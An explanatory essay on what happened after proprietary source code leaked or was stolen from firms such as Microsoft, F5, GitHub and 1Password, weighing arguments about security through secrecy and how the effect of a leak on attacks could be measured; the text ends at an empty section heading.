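# What happened after proprietary source code leaked, and what it suggests about secrecy as a defence

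## What a source code leak exposes

Source code is the human-readable text that programmers write and from which a program is built. Some developers publish theirs as open-source software, but most companies that sell software keep it secret, partly to stop competitors from copying it and partly because they believe attackers work more slowly when they cannot read it. Since 2003, leaks and thefts have exposed source code from Microsoft, Valve, Nvidia, GitHub and many others. Each leak is a rough test of how much protection secrecy gave, because if it had been holding attackers back, attacks on the product should rise once the code is out. How much a leak can test depends on what it contained and how much outsiders could already learn without it.

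### Shipped programs and server code

Before most programs run, a tool called a compiler translates their source code into machine instructions. Customers receive the result, called the binary, which omits much of what the programmer wrote. Suppose a programmer writes a line that locks an account after five failed logins, calls the counter "failed_logins", and adds a comment that administrators skip this check for now. The binary doesn't contain the comment, and usually doesn't contain the name either. It contains an instruction to compare a number in memory with five and to jump elsewhere if it is larger. The binary keeps all of the program's behaviour, including any mistakes, because the machine has to carry it out.

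Anyone with a copy of the binary can therefore study it. A disassembler lists the machine instructions, and a decompiler reconstructs something close to source code. The US National Security Agency built a toolkit that does both, and its flyer, *GHIDRA*, lists Windows, Mac OS and Linux programs among those it can analyse. *Binary Decompilation LLM with Feedback-Driven Multi-Turn Refinement* (2026) points out that most real-world software reaches its users only in executable form. Defenders therefore need these tools as much as attackers do. Newer decompilers use large language models, either to translate machine instructions into source code in one step or to clean up the output of an older decompiler.

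Finding flaws in a compiled program is still harder than finding them in its source code. Methods for source code are far more mature than those for binaries, according to *VulDec* (2026), which presents a system for closing the gap. Automatic detectors also tend to degrade or fail on decompiled code. But the gap is shrinking. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Mythos Preview could reverse-engineer closed-source software and develop exploits for it. Keeping the source code secret therefore still makes a shipped program harder to study, but by less than it used to. Top-tier attackers have always had the resources to overcome that difficulty. These are well-funded groups, usually working for a state, that can study binaries, steal code quietly and buy exploits.

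Outsiders can't decompile code that runs only on a company's own servers, because customers of a web service receive answers to their requests but never the binary. They can probe the service and guess at its workings from the replies. A leak of server code can therefore reveal things that outsiders could not have learned by decompiling.

Many companies have both sorts of code. In May 2026 CrowdSec, a security company, lost private repositories (the stores in which a team keeps its code and the history of changes to it) that held its web console, cloud routines and connectors, while its main detection engine was already open source (CrowdSec, 2026). GitHub, which hosts code for other companies, sells one product in both forms. Customers run GitHub Enterprise Server on their own machines, and GitHub runs Enterprise Cloud for them. After intruders copied GitHub's internal code in May 2026,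 GitHub told Server customers to act immediately and Cloud customers that they didn't need to do anything (*Investigation update*, 2026). The owner of server code can repair it for everyone at once, but a repair to shipped code has to reach every customer, and some are slow to install it.

### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner did not permit. The *vulnerability* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, also covers weaknesses in security procedures and internal controls. An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability. Researchers often write a harmless version, called a proof of concept, to show a maker that the flaw is real. Exploitation in the wild is the use of an exploit against real victims. Such exploitation after a leak would show, much more than the discovery of flaws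 would, that secrecy had been protecting people.

The maker fixes a flaw with a patch, a change to the program that protects only the machines on which someone installs it. Some flaws are never patched, often because the maker has abandoned the product. *Improving Definitions of Common Terms*, from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of vulnerabilities, calls these flaws "forever days".

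The name plays on "zero-day", a term with several competing meanings. NIST's *zero day attack* entry requires only that the vulnerability was previously unknown. One of CERT/CC's definitions depends on whether attacks began before the public knew of the flaw, and does not refer to the software's maker. For judging leaks, the most useful meaning is a flaw that attackers exploit before the maker has published a fix, which is close to TechTarget's definition of *zero-day vulnerability*. Once such a flaw is public, people call it an n-day or one-day. The distinction matters because someone who finds a new flaw in leaked code has a potential zero-day, and customers have no patch to install against it.

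The best-known public record of exploitation is the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA set up in 2021. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* gives three conditions for an entry. The flaw must have a CVE number, the standard public identifier for vulnerabilities; there must be reliable evidence that someone has exploited it in the wild; and a clear remedy, such as an update, must exist. Failed attempts count as exploitation, including attacks on a honeypot, a decoy machine set up to attract intruders. Scanning for vulnerable machines and publishing a proof of concept do not count.

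A catalogue entry affects how soon US federal agencies must fix a flaw. In June, CISA (2026) issued a directive, BOD 26-04, that ranks repairs partly by whether a flaw is in the catalogue. ExecutiveGov reported that it revoked two earlier directives. Agencies have three days to fix a listed flaw on a machine exposed to the internet if attackers can automate the attack or gain total control through it, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

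The catalogue's rules limit its use as evidence about leaks. Customers normally have no fix to install for a flaw in server-only code, so such a flaw will seldom qualify for an entry, however badly attackers abused it. Absence from the catalogue is therefore stronger evidence against exploitation for a product like Windows than for a service like Twitch.

### What a dump may contain

Intruders who steal source code usually copy whole repositories, which also hold other material. The roughly 3,800 repositories taken from GitHub contained internal configuration data as well as proprietary code, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Security incident impacting GitHub internal repositories* (2026). Four kinds of repository content are relevant to later attacks, and the owner's options differ sharply between them.

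Design knowledge is what a reader of the code learns about how a system works and how its owner defends it. When a state-backed group stole part of the code of BIG-IP, a line of network equipment from the US company F5, CISA ordered federal agencies to respond. FedRAMP's *Responding to CISA Emergency Directive 26-01* (2025) reproduces CISA's reasoning, which was based on what the thief could now do: analyse the code by reading and running it, look for "logical flaws and zero-day vulnerabilities", and build exploits for them.

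No owner can take back design knowledge once it leaks. It can search its own code harder than the thief does and patch the flaws it finds. F5 announced a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, soon after its code was stolen. An owner can also rebuild the exposed part, which is slow and expensive, or do nothing and let the knowledge become outdated as the code changes. CrowdSec took some comfort from the fact that most of its leaked code had changed a good deal in the four months before it heard of the leak. Design knowledge also includes a company's security design, its internal account of how its systems are protected, watched and administered. Replacing that may mean changing how people work as well as the programs.

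Embedded secrets are passwords, keys and access tokens that programmers have left in the code or beside it. They are the most urgent part of a leak because anyone who holds them can use them without skill or study. They are also the part an owner can most fully neutralise, by revoking and replacing them. GitHub began replacing its critical secrets on the day it detected the intrusion, starting with the most powerful. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, replaced its automation tokens after a gang took its private code and demanded a ransom. CrowdSec searched its exposed code for live credentials and said it had found none so far. An exposed secret can also cause a source code leak. *Top Source Code Leaks, 2020-2026*, a list from the security vendor Cycode, includes a Mercedes-Benz employee's token that was in a public repository from September 2023 and gave anyone who found it access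 to the company's internal code.

Revoking a credential can take more work than changing a password. When GitHub replaced the key it uses to sign Enterprise Server updates, administrators had to install the matching public key themselves or their next upgrade would fail. A code-signing certificate identifies who made a program, and operating systems check it before trusting the program. Cancelling one therefore also affects the legitimate programs its owner signed with it.

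After a leak, the owner sometimes strengthens the protection behind the exposed secret. In November 2026 an intruder at the password manager 1Password copied source code and also obtained tokens from some of the invitation and account recovery links that the company emails to customers. A token alone would not open an account, because the user also needed a single sign-on login or an emailed code. 1Password nevertheless lengthened the emailed codes from six digits, which allow only a million combinations, to ten characters, according to The Hacker News' *1Password Hacked, Customer Data and Source Code Stolen in GitHub Account Breach* (2026).

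A company's records of unfixed flaws, such as bug reports, test results and messages from outside researchers, save an attacker from having to search for the flaws. The F5 thief took some of these records along with the code. The maker then has to release patches, and its customers have to install them, before the thief can use the flaws. FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for government use, gave its providers a week from 15 October 2025 to install F5's updates or otherwise deal with the danger, and told them to disconnect devices too old for support.

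Leaks of working attack tools are rarer, since few organisations write them. Those that do include intelligence agencies, surveillance firms and criminals. Cycode's list includes Shai-Hulud, a program for stealing credentials and hijacking repositories, whose code appeared briefly on GitHub in May 2026. The owner of a leaked tool can do almost nothing except warn the companies whose products the tool attacks. It cannot patch those products itself, and it cannot recall the copies. A leaked tool also takes much less work to use than leaked product code, which an attacker must study for flaws before writing an exploit.

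Leaks of source code often include personal data as well. Its exposure can seriously harm the people concerned, but is little help in judging the value of secret code. *Meta Says Hackers Took Code, Personal Data of 1,500 in GitHub Breach* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Meta warned some 1,500 people that hackers had taken their details along with its code. Meta estimated that personal data made up about 1% of the stolen data. The company also replaced the secrets it found in the affected repositories, according to InternetUA's *Хакери викрали код Meta та дані 1500 людей через GitHub* (2026).

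### Leak and theft

A leak makes source code available to the public, by accident or on purpose. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally included the source code of its programming assistant, Claude Code, in a package that anyone could download. The source code of Konami's game *Metal Gear Solid 2* was leaked through the message board 4chan and two file-sharing sites, according to *Konami Sues To Find Metal Gear Solid 2 Source Code Leakers* (Parrish, 2026). Petty criminals, security researchers and rival firms can all read leaked code, and the owner's staff can see exactly what those readers have.

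An intruder who steals code may keep it private, sell it or publish it. At first, only the thief learns anything from it. A week after disclosing that its code had been stolen, F5 said it had not seen the material shared publicly or on the dark web (*Lessons we are learning from our security incident*, 2025, the company's own account, by its security chief). One would expect this if a state had wanted the code for its own use. Criminals tend to look for a buyer. SecurityWeek's *GitHub Confirms Hack Impacting 3,800 Internal Repositories* describes how the group that stole from GitHub boasted of the theft and advertised what it had taken on an underground forum.

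Previously leaked code can be hard to tell from newly stolen code. *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (Amir, 2026) reports that code on sale in September 2026 as the product of a new breach at the French AI company Mistral looked much like material that had leaked in May. Breaches can also be reported months after they happen. The AI music company Suno dated its breach to November, and *A hacker accessed Suno source code* (Holt, 2026) reported on it the following July.

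Public leaks and quiet thefts test secrecy in different ways. A public leak mostly gives the code to people who could not have obtained it themselves, so if secrecy had been holding back ordinary attackers, the effect should be visible after a leak. The most capable attackers may learn little from it. A quiet theft gives the code to one capable group, whose later attacks may go unnoticed for years, so the absence of known attacks afterwards is weaker evidence of safety than it would be after a public leak.

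In a theft, an intruder who can read a repository can sometimes also write to it. At 1Password, the attacker pushed malicious code to the company's own services and used it to download customer data. The break-in itself causes this kind of damage, which would have been possible even if the source code had been public from the start.

### Leaks as natural experiments

A source code leak partly resembles a natural experiment, in which an outside event, rather than the investigator as in a controlled trial, determines who is affected. The investigator then compares those affected with similar ones who were not. In the classic case, from London in the 1850s, John Snow compared cholera deaths among customers of two companies that supplied water to houses in the same streets, one of which had moved its intake to a cleaner stretch of the Thames. In a leak, one product's code becomes public on a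 known day while the code of comparable products stays secret. However, thieves choose their victims, often because they are already attractive to attack, and owners start patching and revoking within days, so any attacks that follow reflect both the leak and the response to it.

The main cases appear below, dated by the leak, or by the owner's disclosure where a theft came to light later. The source for LastPass, a password manager, is The Verge's August 2022 report *LastPass confirms attackers stole some source code*.

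| Date | Owner | Material exposed | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2003 | Valve | Code of the unreleased game *Half-Life 2* | Yes |
| Feb 2004 | Microsoft | Parts of Windows 2000 and Windows NT 4.0 | Yes |
| Jul 2015 | Hacking Team | Surveillance tools, exploits, emails | Yes |
| Aug 2016 – Apr 2017 | US National Security Agency | Attack tools and exploits | Yes |
| Apr 2020 | Valve | Older code of *Counter-Strike: Global Offensive* and *Team Fortress 2* | Yes |
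| Sep 2020 | Microsoft | Windows XP and Windows Server 2003 | Yes |
| Oct 2021 | Twitch | Server code, internal tools, payment records | Yes |
| Feb 2022 | Nvidia | Code, staff credentials, code-signing certificates | In part |
| Mar 2022 | Samsung | Code for Galaxy phones | Yes |
| Mar 2022 | Microsoft | Parts of Bing and Cortana | Yes |
| Aug 2022 | LastPass | Part of its code, technical information | Not known |
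| Oct 2025 | F5 | Part of BIG-IP's code, records of unfixed flaws | No sign a week after disclosure |
| Nov 2025 | Suno | Code, including how it collected songs | Details reached the press |
| Mar 2026 | Anthropic | Code of Claude Code | Yes |
| May 2026 | GitHub | About 3,800 internal repositories | Advertised on a forum |
| May 2026 | Grafana Labs | Private code | Held for ransom |
| May 2026 | CrowdSec | Private server code | Reported as leaked in September |
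| May 2026 | Mistral | Code | Leaked; similar code on sale in September |
| By Jun 2026 | Konami | Code of *Metal Gear Solid 2* | Yes |
| Oct 2026 | Meta | Code for some products, embedded secrets, staff data | Not known |
| Nov 2026 | 1Password | Private code, customer account data | Not known |

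## Three views of what secret source code is worth

Security specialists disagreed about the value of keeping code secret well before most of these leaks. Some think secrecy makes attacks slower and more expensive. Others think a system's safety depends on how well it is built, whether or not its code gets out. A third view is that the code matters less than the keys, passwords and lists of flaws that people store with it.

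### Secrecy raises attackers' costs

To break into a program, an attacker usually has to find a flaw, understand it and write an exploit. Source code saves work at each step. Names and comments show what the programmer meant to do, and the newest parts, where experienced testers expect most of the bugs, are easier to pick out. The owner gains much less from exposure, since its own staff could already read the code. If these premises hold, a leak makes attacks easier without improving the defence, so more attacks should follow.

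The defender also has the harder task, because an attacker needs only one vulnerability. Ross Anderson quantified this imbalance in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, a paper he gave at Toulouse in 2002. In his example, a system has a million bugs, each of which appears on average once in a billion hours of testing. An attacker needs about 1,000 hours to find one. A defender who tests for a million hours will find roughly 1,000 bugs, with about a one in a thousand chance that the attacker's bug is among them.

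The main statistical evidence for this view is a 2010 paper by Sam Ransbotham of Boston College, which LinuxInsider's *FOSS* summarised when it came out. Ransbotham used two years of alerts from 960 clients of SecureWorks, a company that monitors other firms' networks. The clients' intrusion detection systems, which compare traffic with the patterns of known attacks, raised some 400 million alerts. He linked these to flaws in the US National Vulnerability Database and sorted the affected products by hand into open and closed source. He compared the two groups with nonlinear regression and other models, according to HITB's *Open-Source Could Mean an Open Door for Hackers* (2010).

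Ransbotham reported that attackers were more likely to exploit a flaw in open-source software than one in closed-source software. They also began about three days sooner and made more attempts, and their attacks spread about 50% more widely (HITB gives this figure as a difference in frequency). *Does Open Source Code Increase Risk of Attacks based on Software Vulnerabilities?* (Ransbotham, 2016), a later version of the study, gives a likely reason in its abstract. Many readers may catch flaws before an open-source program is released, but once someone discovers a flaw in the released version, attackers can read the code to learn how best to exploit it.

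Ransbotham did not conclude that open-source software is less secure. According to Xakep (2010), his reasons included that open-source projects may catch more flaws before release, that the remaining flaws may be less important, and that readable code also helps the people who write patches. Dave Aitel, of the security company Immunity, was harsher. In *Open Source Not Exploited More Often* (2010), he objected that a single widely exploited flaw in the blogging program WordPress could skew the whole result. He also pointed out that Microsoft bundles its fixes, so attackers have reason to write only one exploit per bundle, whereas open-source projects release fixes as they go.

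Aitel's most serious objection, as far as leaks are concerned, is that the study ignores zero-days. Its alerts came from systems looking for known attacks, but the main fear after a leak is that someone will find a flaw nobody knows about. The study also compares products that were always open with products that were always closed. Readers of an open-source project can see each fix as programmers write it, which shows them where the flaw is, while a leak usually gives them one old copy of the code. The study is therefore decent evidence that readable code speeds up attacks on known flaws by a few days, but weak evidence that a leak leads to attacks on unknown flaws.

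In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), Peter Swire, a law professor who had been the Clinton administration's chief counsellor for privacy, tried to work out when secrecy helps. His first example is a pit covered by leaves. It may well catch the first trespasser, but not the second, who has seen or heard where it is. Secrecy therefore works best when attackers can't try repeatedly, don't learn from each attempt and can't tell others what they learned.

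Packaged software fails on all three counts. Swire imagines a maker that sets traps on eleven of the twelve routes into its program, so that one wrong step freezes the program for good. The traps would stop someone with a single copy. A hacker with many copies can try one route after another, lose a few copies, and post the safe route online. Swire makes an exception for surveillance, because an intruder can walk past a hidden camera without learning that it is there. Secrecy about how a defender watches a system can therefore keep its value through many attacks.

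In a later article, Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, asked how much disclosure helps attackers and, separately, how much it helps defenders. The answers give four cases:

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

Disclosure tends to do harm in the military case, where the defenders are a known group whose superiors can order them to adopt a better defence. It does more good where a system has many independent users, and nobody can inform only the friendly ones or make them act. By this reasoning, openness is more useful for a widely sold program than for a service that a company runs on its own servers.

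### A sound system survives exposure

The opposing view goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher system "must not require secrecy" and that the enemy should be able to steal it "without causing trouble" (translation given in Hoepman and Jacobs, *Increased security through open source*, 2008). Only the key, which the correspondents can change, has to stay secret. The reasoning is that too many people know a system's design for it to stay secret for long, and that designers can build ciphers strong enough to resist an enemy who knows everything except the key. Designers should therefore assume from the start that the enemy has the design.

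This rule is for designers. It doesn't imply that a system built to depend on secrecy will survive losing it, and it doesn't forbid secrets. CITP's *Security by Obscurity*, a reply to Swire on a Princeton University blog, gives two reasons why keys make better secrets than designs. People can use different keys at different times and places, which limits the damage when they lose one. They can also calculate how much work it would take to guess a random key, but they can't do that for a design.

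Applying Kerckhoffs's principle to source code is a further step. In his time, a system's design and its implementation were hardly different. Hoepman and Jacobs accept that a modern program is so complex that it will contain bugs however hard people look for them, but they still think its makers should publish the code.

Their argument depends on separating three things that people often call security. They use "security" for the number and severity of a system's vulnerabilities, "exposure" for the likelihood of a successful attack, and "risk" for that likelihood combined with the damage the attack would do. Publishing code adds no bugs, so it doesn't change security, but it raises exposure at first because the existing bugs become easier to see.

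Hoepman and Jacobs maintain that closed code eventually becomes about as exposed as open code. Secret code leaks, as part of the Windows code did in 2004, when someone published an exploit based on it within days. Attackers can also find flaws with a disassembler, and some keep quiet about them so that the maker never issues a patch. Customers can't fix the flaws themselves, so they wait weeks or months for the maker to do it, or for ever if it has gone out of business or dropped the product. Users of open-source software can inspect and repair the code themselves or hire someone to assess it. Hoepman and Jacobs cite evidence that open-source patches arrive almost twice as fast, and they expect programmers to take more care over code that strangers will read. They limit their argument to general-purpose computers, since the software in embedded devices is often hard to patch.

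A leak provides only part of what Hoepman and Jacobs recommend. Attackers can read the code, but customers get no right to change it and rebuild the program, and the maker is still the only source of official patches. If Hoepman and Jacobs are right, a leak should cause the temporary rise in exposure without most of the lasting improvement, unless it pushes the maker into fixing the code.

Hoepman and Jacobs's other example, the voting-machine maker Diebold, shows how secrecy can hurt the people it is supposed to protect. In early 2003 outsiders found the source code of its touch-screen machines on an unprotected company server, and copies spread online. Tadayoshi Kohno, Adam Stubblefield, Aviel Rubin and Dan Wallach studied the code and reported in *Analysis of an Electronic Voting System* that the machine did not check cryptographically that the smartcard used to activate it was genuine,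 so a voter could make cards at home and vote many times. The programmers had also put the key for encrypting votes in the source code, so every machine shared it. Diebold replied that election procedures would prevent such fraud.

Election officials had bought these machines without being able to see any of this. The flaws were there before the leak, and anyone who took a machine apart could have found them. After the leak, independent researchers could describe the flaws in public, and officials could no longer ignore them. Diebold is a good example of secret code that was worse than customers believed, but it is less useful as a guide to how often that happens, because researchers have more reason to write about leaked code when it is terrible.

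Anderson took a position between the two camps. In *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, he restated his Toulouse paper's theorem that, under certain assumptions, openness helps attackers and defenders equally. The theorem builds on research into software reliability. Testers find the most obvious bugs first, so each further hour of testing turns up fewer. After t hours of testing and repair, the chance of a failure in the next hour is roughly K/t, where K depends on the quality of the original code. If K is 1, a program that has had 10,000 hours of testing will fail about once in 10,000 hours, and an attacker is looking for one of those failures.

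Suppose bugs are λ times harder to find without the source code. Anderson quotes an estimate that λ is between 3 and 5 for mature systems. If the defenders tested with the code and the attackers search without it, the attackers' chance of success in any hour drops to K/(λt). But if the defenders also tested without the code, their t hours of testing counted for only t/λ hours with it. The two effects cancel out, and the chance goes back to K/t. With λ at 5, for instance, 10,000 hours of testing without the code removes only as many bugs as 2,000 hours with it. But an attacker without the code is also five times slower, and so still needs about 10,000 hours to find a bug.

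The theorem compares a system that has always been open with one that has always been closed. A leak instead gives the attacker the code while the program still contains all the bugs that testers missed without it. In the example, the attacker's search falls from 10,000 hours to 2,000, and the defenders would need another 8,000 hours of testing with the code to bring it back to 10,000. The arithmetic behind Anderson's equivalence therefore implies that a leak of long-closed code raises exposure by up to a factor of λ. The true factor would be smaller, since the maker's own staff test with the code. But Anderson thought their contribution was soon outweighed by that of outside testers, of whom a large commercial product might have tens of thousands.

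He stated his assumptions carefully: a system has enough bugs for statistics to work, the bugs are independent of each other, people find them at random, and the maker fixes them immediately. Real systems depart from all of these. One of his examples is the processors that banks use to protect cash-machine PINs. Their design was fairly obscure, and for years few people outside the payment industry took any interest in them. Then researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. Either camp could cite this case, because obscurity seemed to keep attackers away for a long time but also kept away people who might have found the weaknesses early enough to fix them.

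Some evidence suggests that openness makes little difference to how many flaws are found. Schryen (2011), in *Is Open Source Security a Myth?*, compared the published vulnerabilities and patches of 17 widely used packages and found no significant difference between open and closed source. A new vulnerability appeared about every 41 days in both the open-source web server Apache 2 and Microsoft's closed-source IIS 5. New vulnerabilities appeared more than twice as often in the open-source browser Firefox 2 as in Internet Explorer 7, but three times as often in Microsoft Office 2003 as in the open-source OpenOffice 2. Schryen warns against ranking products by these intervals, since some programs are larger or have more people looking for flaws in them.

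Schryen's result is compatible with Ransbotham's. Schryen counted published flaws and Ransbotham counted attempts to exploit them, so openness could have little effect on how many flaws become known and still help attackers exploit them sooner. Schryen also cites evidence against relying on volunteers to read code. In OpenBSD, an open-source operating system known for its security, vulnerabilities present from the start had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years.

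Microsoft has publicly sided with Kerckhoffs. In December 2020, after the intruders behind the SolarWinds attack had viewed some of its source code, the company said it did not rely on keeping its code secret to make its products secure. It said many of its employees could read the code, and that it planned its defences on the assumption that attackers knew the code too. In March 2022, after the extortion group Lapsus$ stole code from it, Microsoft repeated that viewing source code does not increase risk.

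The first part of this is a sensible rule for a company whose code thousands of people can read. The claim that viewing the code adds no risk goes further than Kerckhoffs did, because it is true only if Microsoft's products already meet his standard, and Microsoft had an obvious reason to reassure customers just after a theft. If Microsoft doesn't need secrecy, it is also unclear why it keeps most of its code secret. Swire (2006) argues in *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* that firms have a competitive motive for secrecy that is largely independent of security. Microsoft can want to keep its code from rivals without expecting that to stop an attacker.

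### The harm comes from what lies beside the code

The third view focuses on secrets stored with the code, such as keys, whereas the argument over open and closed source is mostly about the programs themselves. Turning stolen code into an attack takes time and may fail, so an attacker who also has a working key will try the key first.

Even a sound design doesn't protect a system whose keys have leaked. A system that follows Kerckhoffs's principle depends only on its keys staying secret, so it can withstand the exposure of anything else. Even people who disagree about code accept that keys must stay secret. Swire assumes that users keep their passwords and keys to themselves in a completely open system, and his 2004 article makes a specific exception for private keys, passwords and the combinations of safes. Leaked code can also expose a key, as with Diebold, where reading the program was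 enough to get it.

Most attackers avoid searching for flaws when they can, and a thief who steals records of unfixed flaws, like those taken from F5, does not need to search. Anderson observed in the mid-2000s that most network attacks used vulnerabilities that had already been published and had a patch available. A maker's private list is just as convenient, and its flaws have no patch yet.

One of Ransbotham's results also supports this view. Security companies distribute signatures, the patterns that intrusion detection systems look for, and a signature partly describes the flaw it protects against. When a signature was available, attackers were more likely to exploit the flaw, and they did it sooner. Ransbotham suggested that they were working backwards from the signature to the exploit. If so, information about a particular flaw helps attackers even when they can't see the source code.

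The evidence for this view is hard to interpret. Owners can often match the use of a stolen key to a log entry and to the repository the key came from, but an attack using a flaw found in stolen code looks like any other zero-day. Investigators will therefore tend to blame the keys more than the code, even if both did harm. Owners can also revoke keys within hours or days, so if the keys did no damage, that may only mean the owner acted quickly.

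### Where the views part

The most obvious test is whether attacks on a product rose after its code leaked. People who think secrecy makes attacks harder expect them to rise, and to stay higher until the owner has found and fixed the flaws that readers of the code can find. Hoepman and Jacobs also expect a rise, but a short one, so a few exploits in the first weeks would not refute their view. Microsoft's position is the easiest to refute, since it allows for no increase. If the harm comes from leaked keys, break-ins should rise sharply and then stop when the owner revokes the keys.

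A count of attacks won't settle the matter unless we also know what the attackers used. An increase caused by stolen passwords would show that the owner had left passwords in the wrong place, but not whether secret code is valuable. The best evidence for the first view would be an attack on real victims that exploited a flaw someone demonstrably found by reading the leaked code.

The views also differ over who learns from a leak. Secrecy can only hinder attackers who are skilled enough to use source code but lack the skill or patience to manage without it. A public leak matters a great deal if there are many such attackers, but little if most attackers either reuse known exploits or can already study binaries. Defenders may learn from a leak too. In the Diebold case, researchers and election officials learned the most, and the leak could count as either a failure of secrecy or a long overdue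 inspection.

Finally, it is doubtful how much of this applies to systems that were never shipped. Schryen's 17 packages are all programs that customers install, as are most of the products in the database Ransbotham used. Swire and Aitel argued about the same limit on a mailing list in 2004. Aitel said that a researcher with a copy of a program controls it completely, and can run, break and restore it as often as necessary. He accepted that web applications are one of the few cases where researchers have to study a program on somebody else's machine. Swire had already named such software as a case where attackers may be unable to try repeatedly.

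Anderson's formulas suggest that secrecy is worth more in such systems. The owner's staff test with the code while every outsider works without it, which is the only situation in his model where the attackers' chance falls to K/(λt). Since outsiders don't even have the binary, λ could be much larger than 5, and a leak would remove all of that advantage at once. But code that only its owner has tested may have had far less testing in total, and much less from hostile outsiders, who Anderson thought were better at finding flaws than people the vendor pays. A leak of such code can also reveal how the owner watches for intruders, which by Swire's account is the kind of secret attackers are least likely to learn just by attacking.

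## How a rise in attacks after a leak could be measured

The effect of a leak on attacks is the number of attacks after the leak minus the number there would have been over the same period if the code had stayed secret. Nobody can observe the second number, which statisticians call the counterfactual, so an investigator has to estimate it. Comparing attack counts from before and after the leak is not enough, because attacks on most products change from year to year anyway.

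The result also depends on what counts as an attack. Ransbotham counted attempts, but a single automated scan can produce thousands of those. Distinct vulnerabilities exploited in the wild are a better unit here, since somebody had to find each one and write an exploit for it. The count should cover only flaws present in the leaked version, because reading that code can't have revealed flaws that programmers added later.

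### Difference-in-differences

The standard way to estimate a counterfactual like this is to use a similar product whose code did not leak. Let L0 and L1 be the number of exploited flaws in the leaked product in the year before and the year after the leak, and C0 and C1 the same counts for the comparison product. The difference-in-differences estimate is

effect of the leak = (L1 − L0) − (C1 − C0)

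For a leaked operating system, C0 and C1 might come from a rival operating system. The first bracket contains the effect of the leak plus everything else that changed that year, such as new attack techniques or better detection. The second contains only the other changes. The subtraction isolates the leak's effect if attacks on the two products would have changed alike without the leak, an assumption known as parallel trends. The products don't need to have started with the same number of attacks.

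Suppose the counts were these:

| | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked product | 8 | 12 |
| Comparison product | 20 | 25 |

The formula gives (12 − 8) − (25 − 20) = −1, which would mean the leak prevented one flaw from being exploited. But the comparison product had many more exploited flaws from the start, so it is more natural to assume that, without the leak, both counts would have grown by the same percentage. The comparison product's count grew by 25%, which would have taken the leaked product from 8 to 10. It actually had 12, so the leak appears to have added two exploited flaws, or 20%. The two methods give opposite results from the same four numbers, so an investigator should choose between them before looking at the data.

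Choosing the comparison product is difficult too. The next version of the leaked product is the most similar, but it probably shares code with the leaked one, so attacks on it may also rise and make the estimate too low. A rival's product avoids this problem, but attackers may neglect it while they work on the leaked code. An attack that moves from one product to the other counts twice, once as a rise and once as a fall, so the estimate will be too high.

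### What pushes the estimate up or down

Thieves choose whose code to steal, and they may choose a product because attackers have recently become more interested in it. The subtraction removes the effect of a product's long-standing popularity with attackers, but not of a recent growth in interest. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's review of the previous year's zero-days, describes an espionage campaign linked to China in which intruders went after technology companies' intellectual property, possibly including source code, which they could use to find new flaws in those companies' products. A group that steals a product's code probably means to attack the product anyway, and might have managed with the binary if the theft had failed. Some of the later attacks would therefore have happened without the stolen code, which makes the estimate too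 high. This bias is smaller for accidental leaks, such as Anthropic's packaging mistake.

The date of a theft is also uncertain. If a thief uses the code in attacks for months before the owner notices, those attacks fall into the "before" period and the estimated rise is too low.

It is also hard to tell where an exploit came from. Attackers don't usually announce which flaws they are using, as F5's *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV)* points out, and CISA doesn't reveal how it knows. Attackers have even less reason to explain how they found a flaw. An investigator can count total attacks without this information, but needs it to separate the effect of the leaked code from that of stolen keys. Blaming the leak for every later exploit gives too high a figure, while counting only exploits traced to the leaked code gives one that is too low, possibly zero.

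Undetected attacks also lower the estimate. Charrier and colleagues counted 90 zero-days in 2025, but these are only the ones that somebody detected and disclosed. They think their count of 14 for edge devices, such as the routers and firewalls at the boundary of a network, is probably too low, because most of these devices can't run the software that detects intruders on ordinary computers. F5's equipment is of this kind. But security teams may watch a product more closely after a well-publicised leak and catch attacks they would previously have missed, which would raise the estimate.

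The maker's response to a leak usually lowers the measured rise in attacks, since patches close some flaws before attackers reach them. A study of whether leaks lead to more attacks should include this effect, because the response is part of what happens after a leak. But its estimate will understate how much protection secrecy gave, because the maker has removed some of the flaws that secrecy was hiding. Patches can also increase attacks, since they show attackers where the flaws were before some customers have installed them.

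Support for a product often ends at around the time its code leaks. New flaws then go unpatched and more attacks succeed, which analysts may blame on the leak. The number of catalogued flaws can fall at the same time, because customers move to newer versions, researchers lose interest, and CISA won't list a flaw that has no clear remedy. The end of support therefore tends to raise estimates of the leak's effect that are based on victims and lower those based on catalogue entries.

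The catalogues also change. CISA added 187 flaws to the KEV catalogue in 2023 and 185 in 2024 (DIGIT, 2026). KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 additions in 2026 by 27 November, 45% more than its figure of 224 for 2025. Some growth of this sort comes from better reporting. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), which reviews the larger catalogue kept by the security company VulnCheck, links a jump in exploited flaws from 2024 to three firms that had begun assigning CVE numbers to WordPress plug-ins on a large scale. A simple before-and-after comparison would count such growth as an effect of the leak. Difference-in-differences removes it only if the catalogue covers both products equally well.

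CISA lists a flaw only if it is relevant to US federal civilian interests, according to runZero's *KEVology*, so flaws in a leaked game are less likely to appear than flaws in a leaked firewall. Counts also vary widely between catalogues. For the first half of 2026, Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* gives 239 exploited flaws on its own list and 82 on CISA's, while Garrity counted 495. VulnCheck's decoy machines recorded attacks on 61 of those 495, and CISA had listed only 12 of the 61. CISA's catalogue began in 2021, so it can't provide a baseline from before the Windows leaks of 2004 and 2020.

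### How large a rise would be visible

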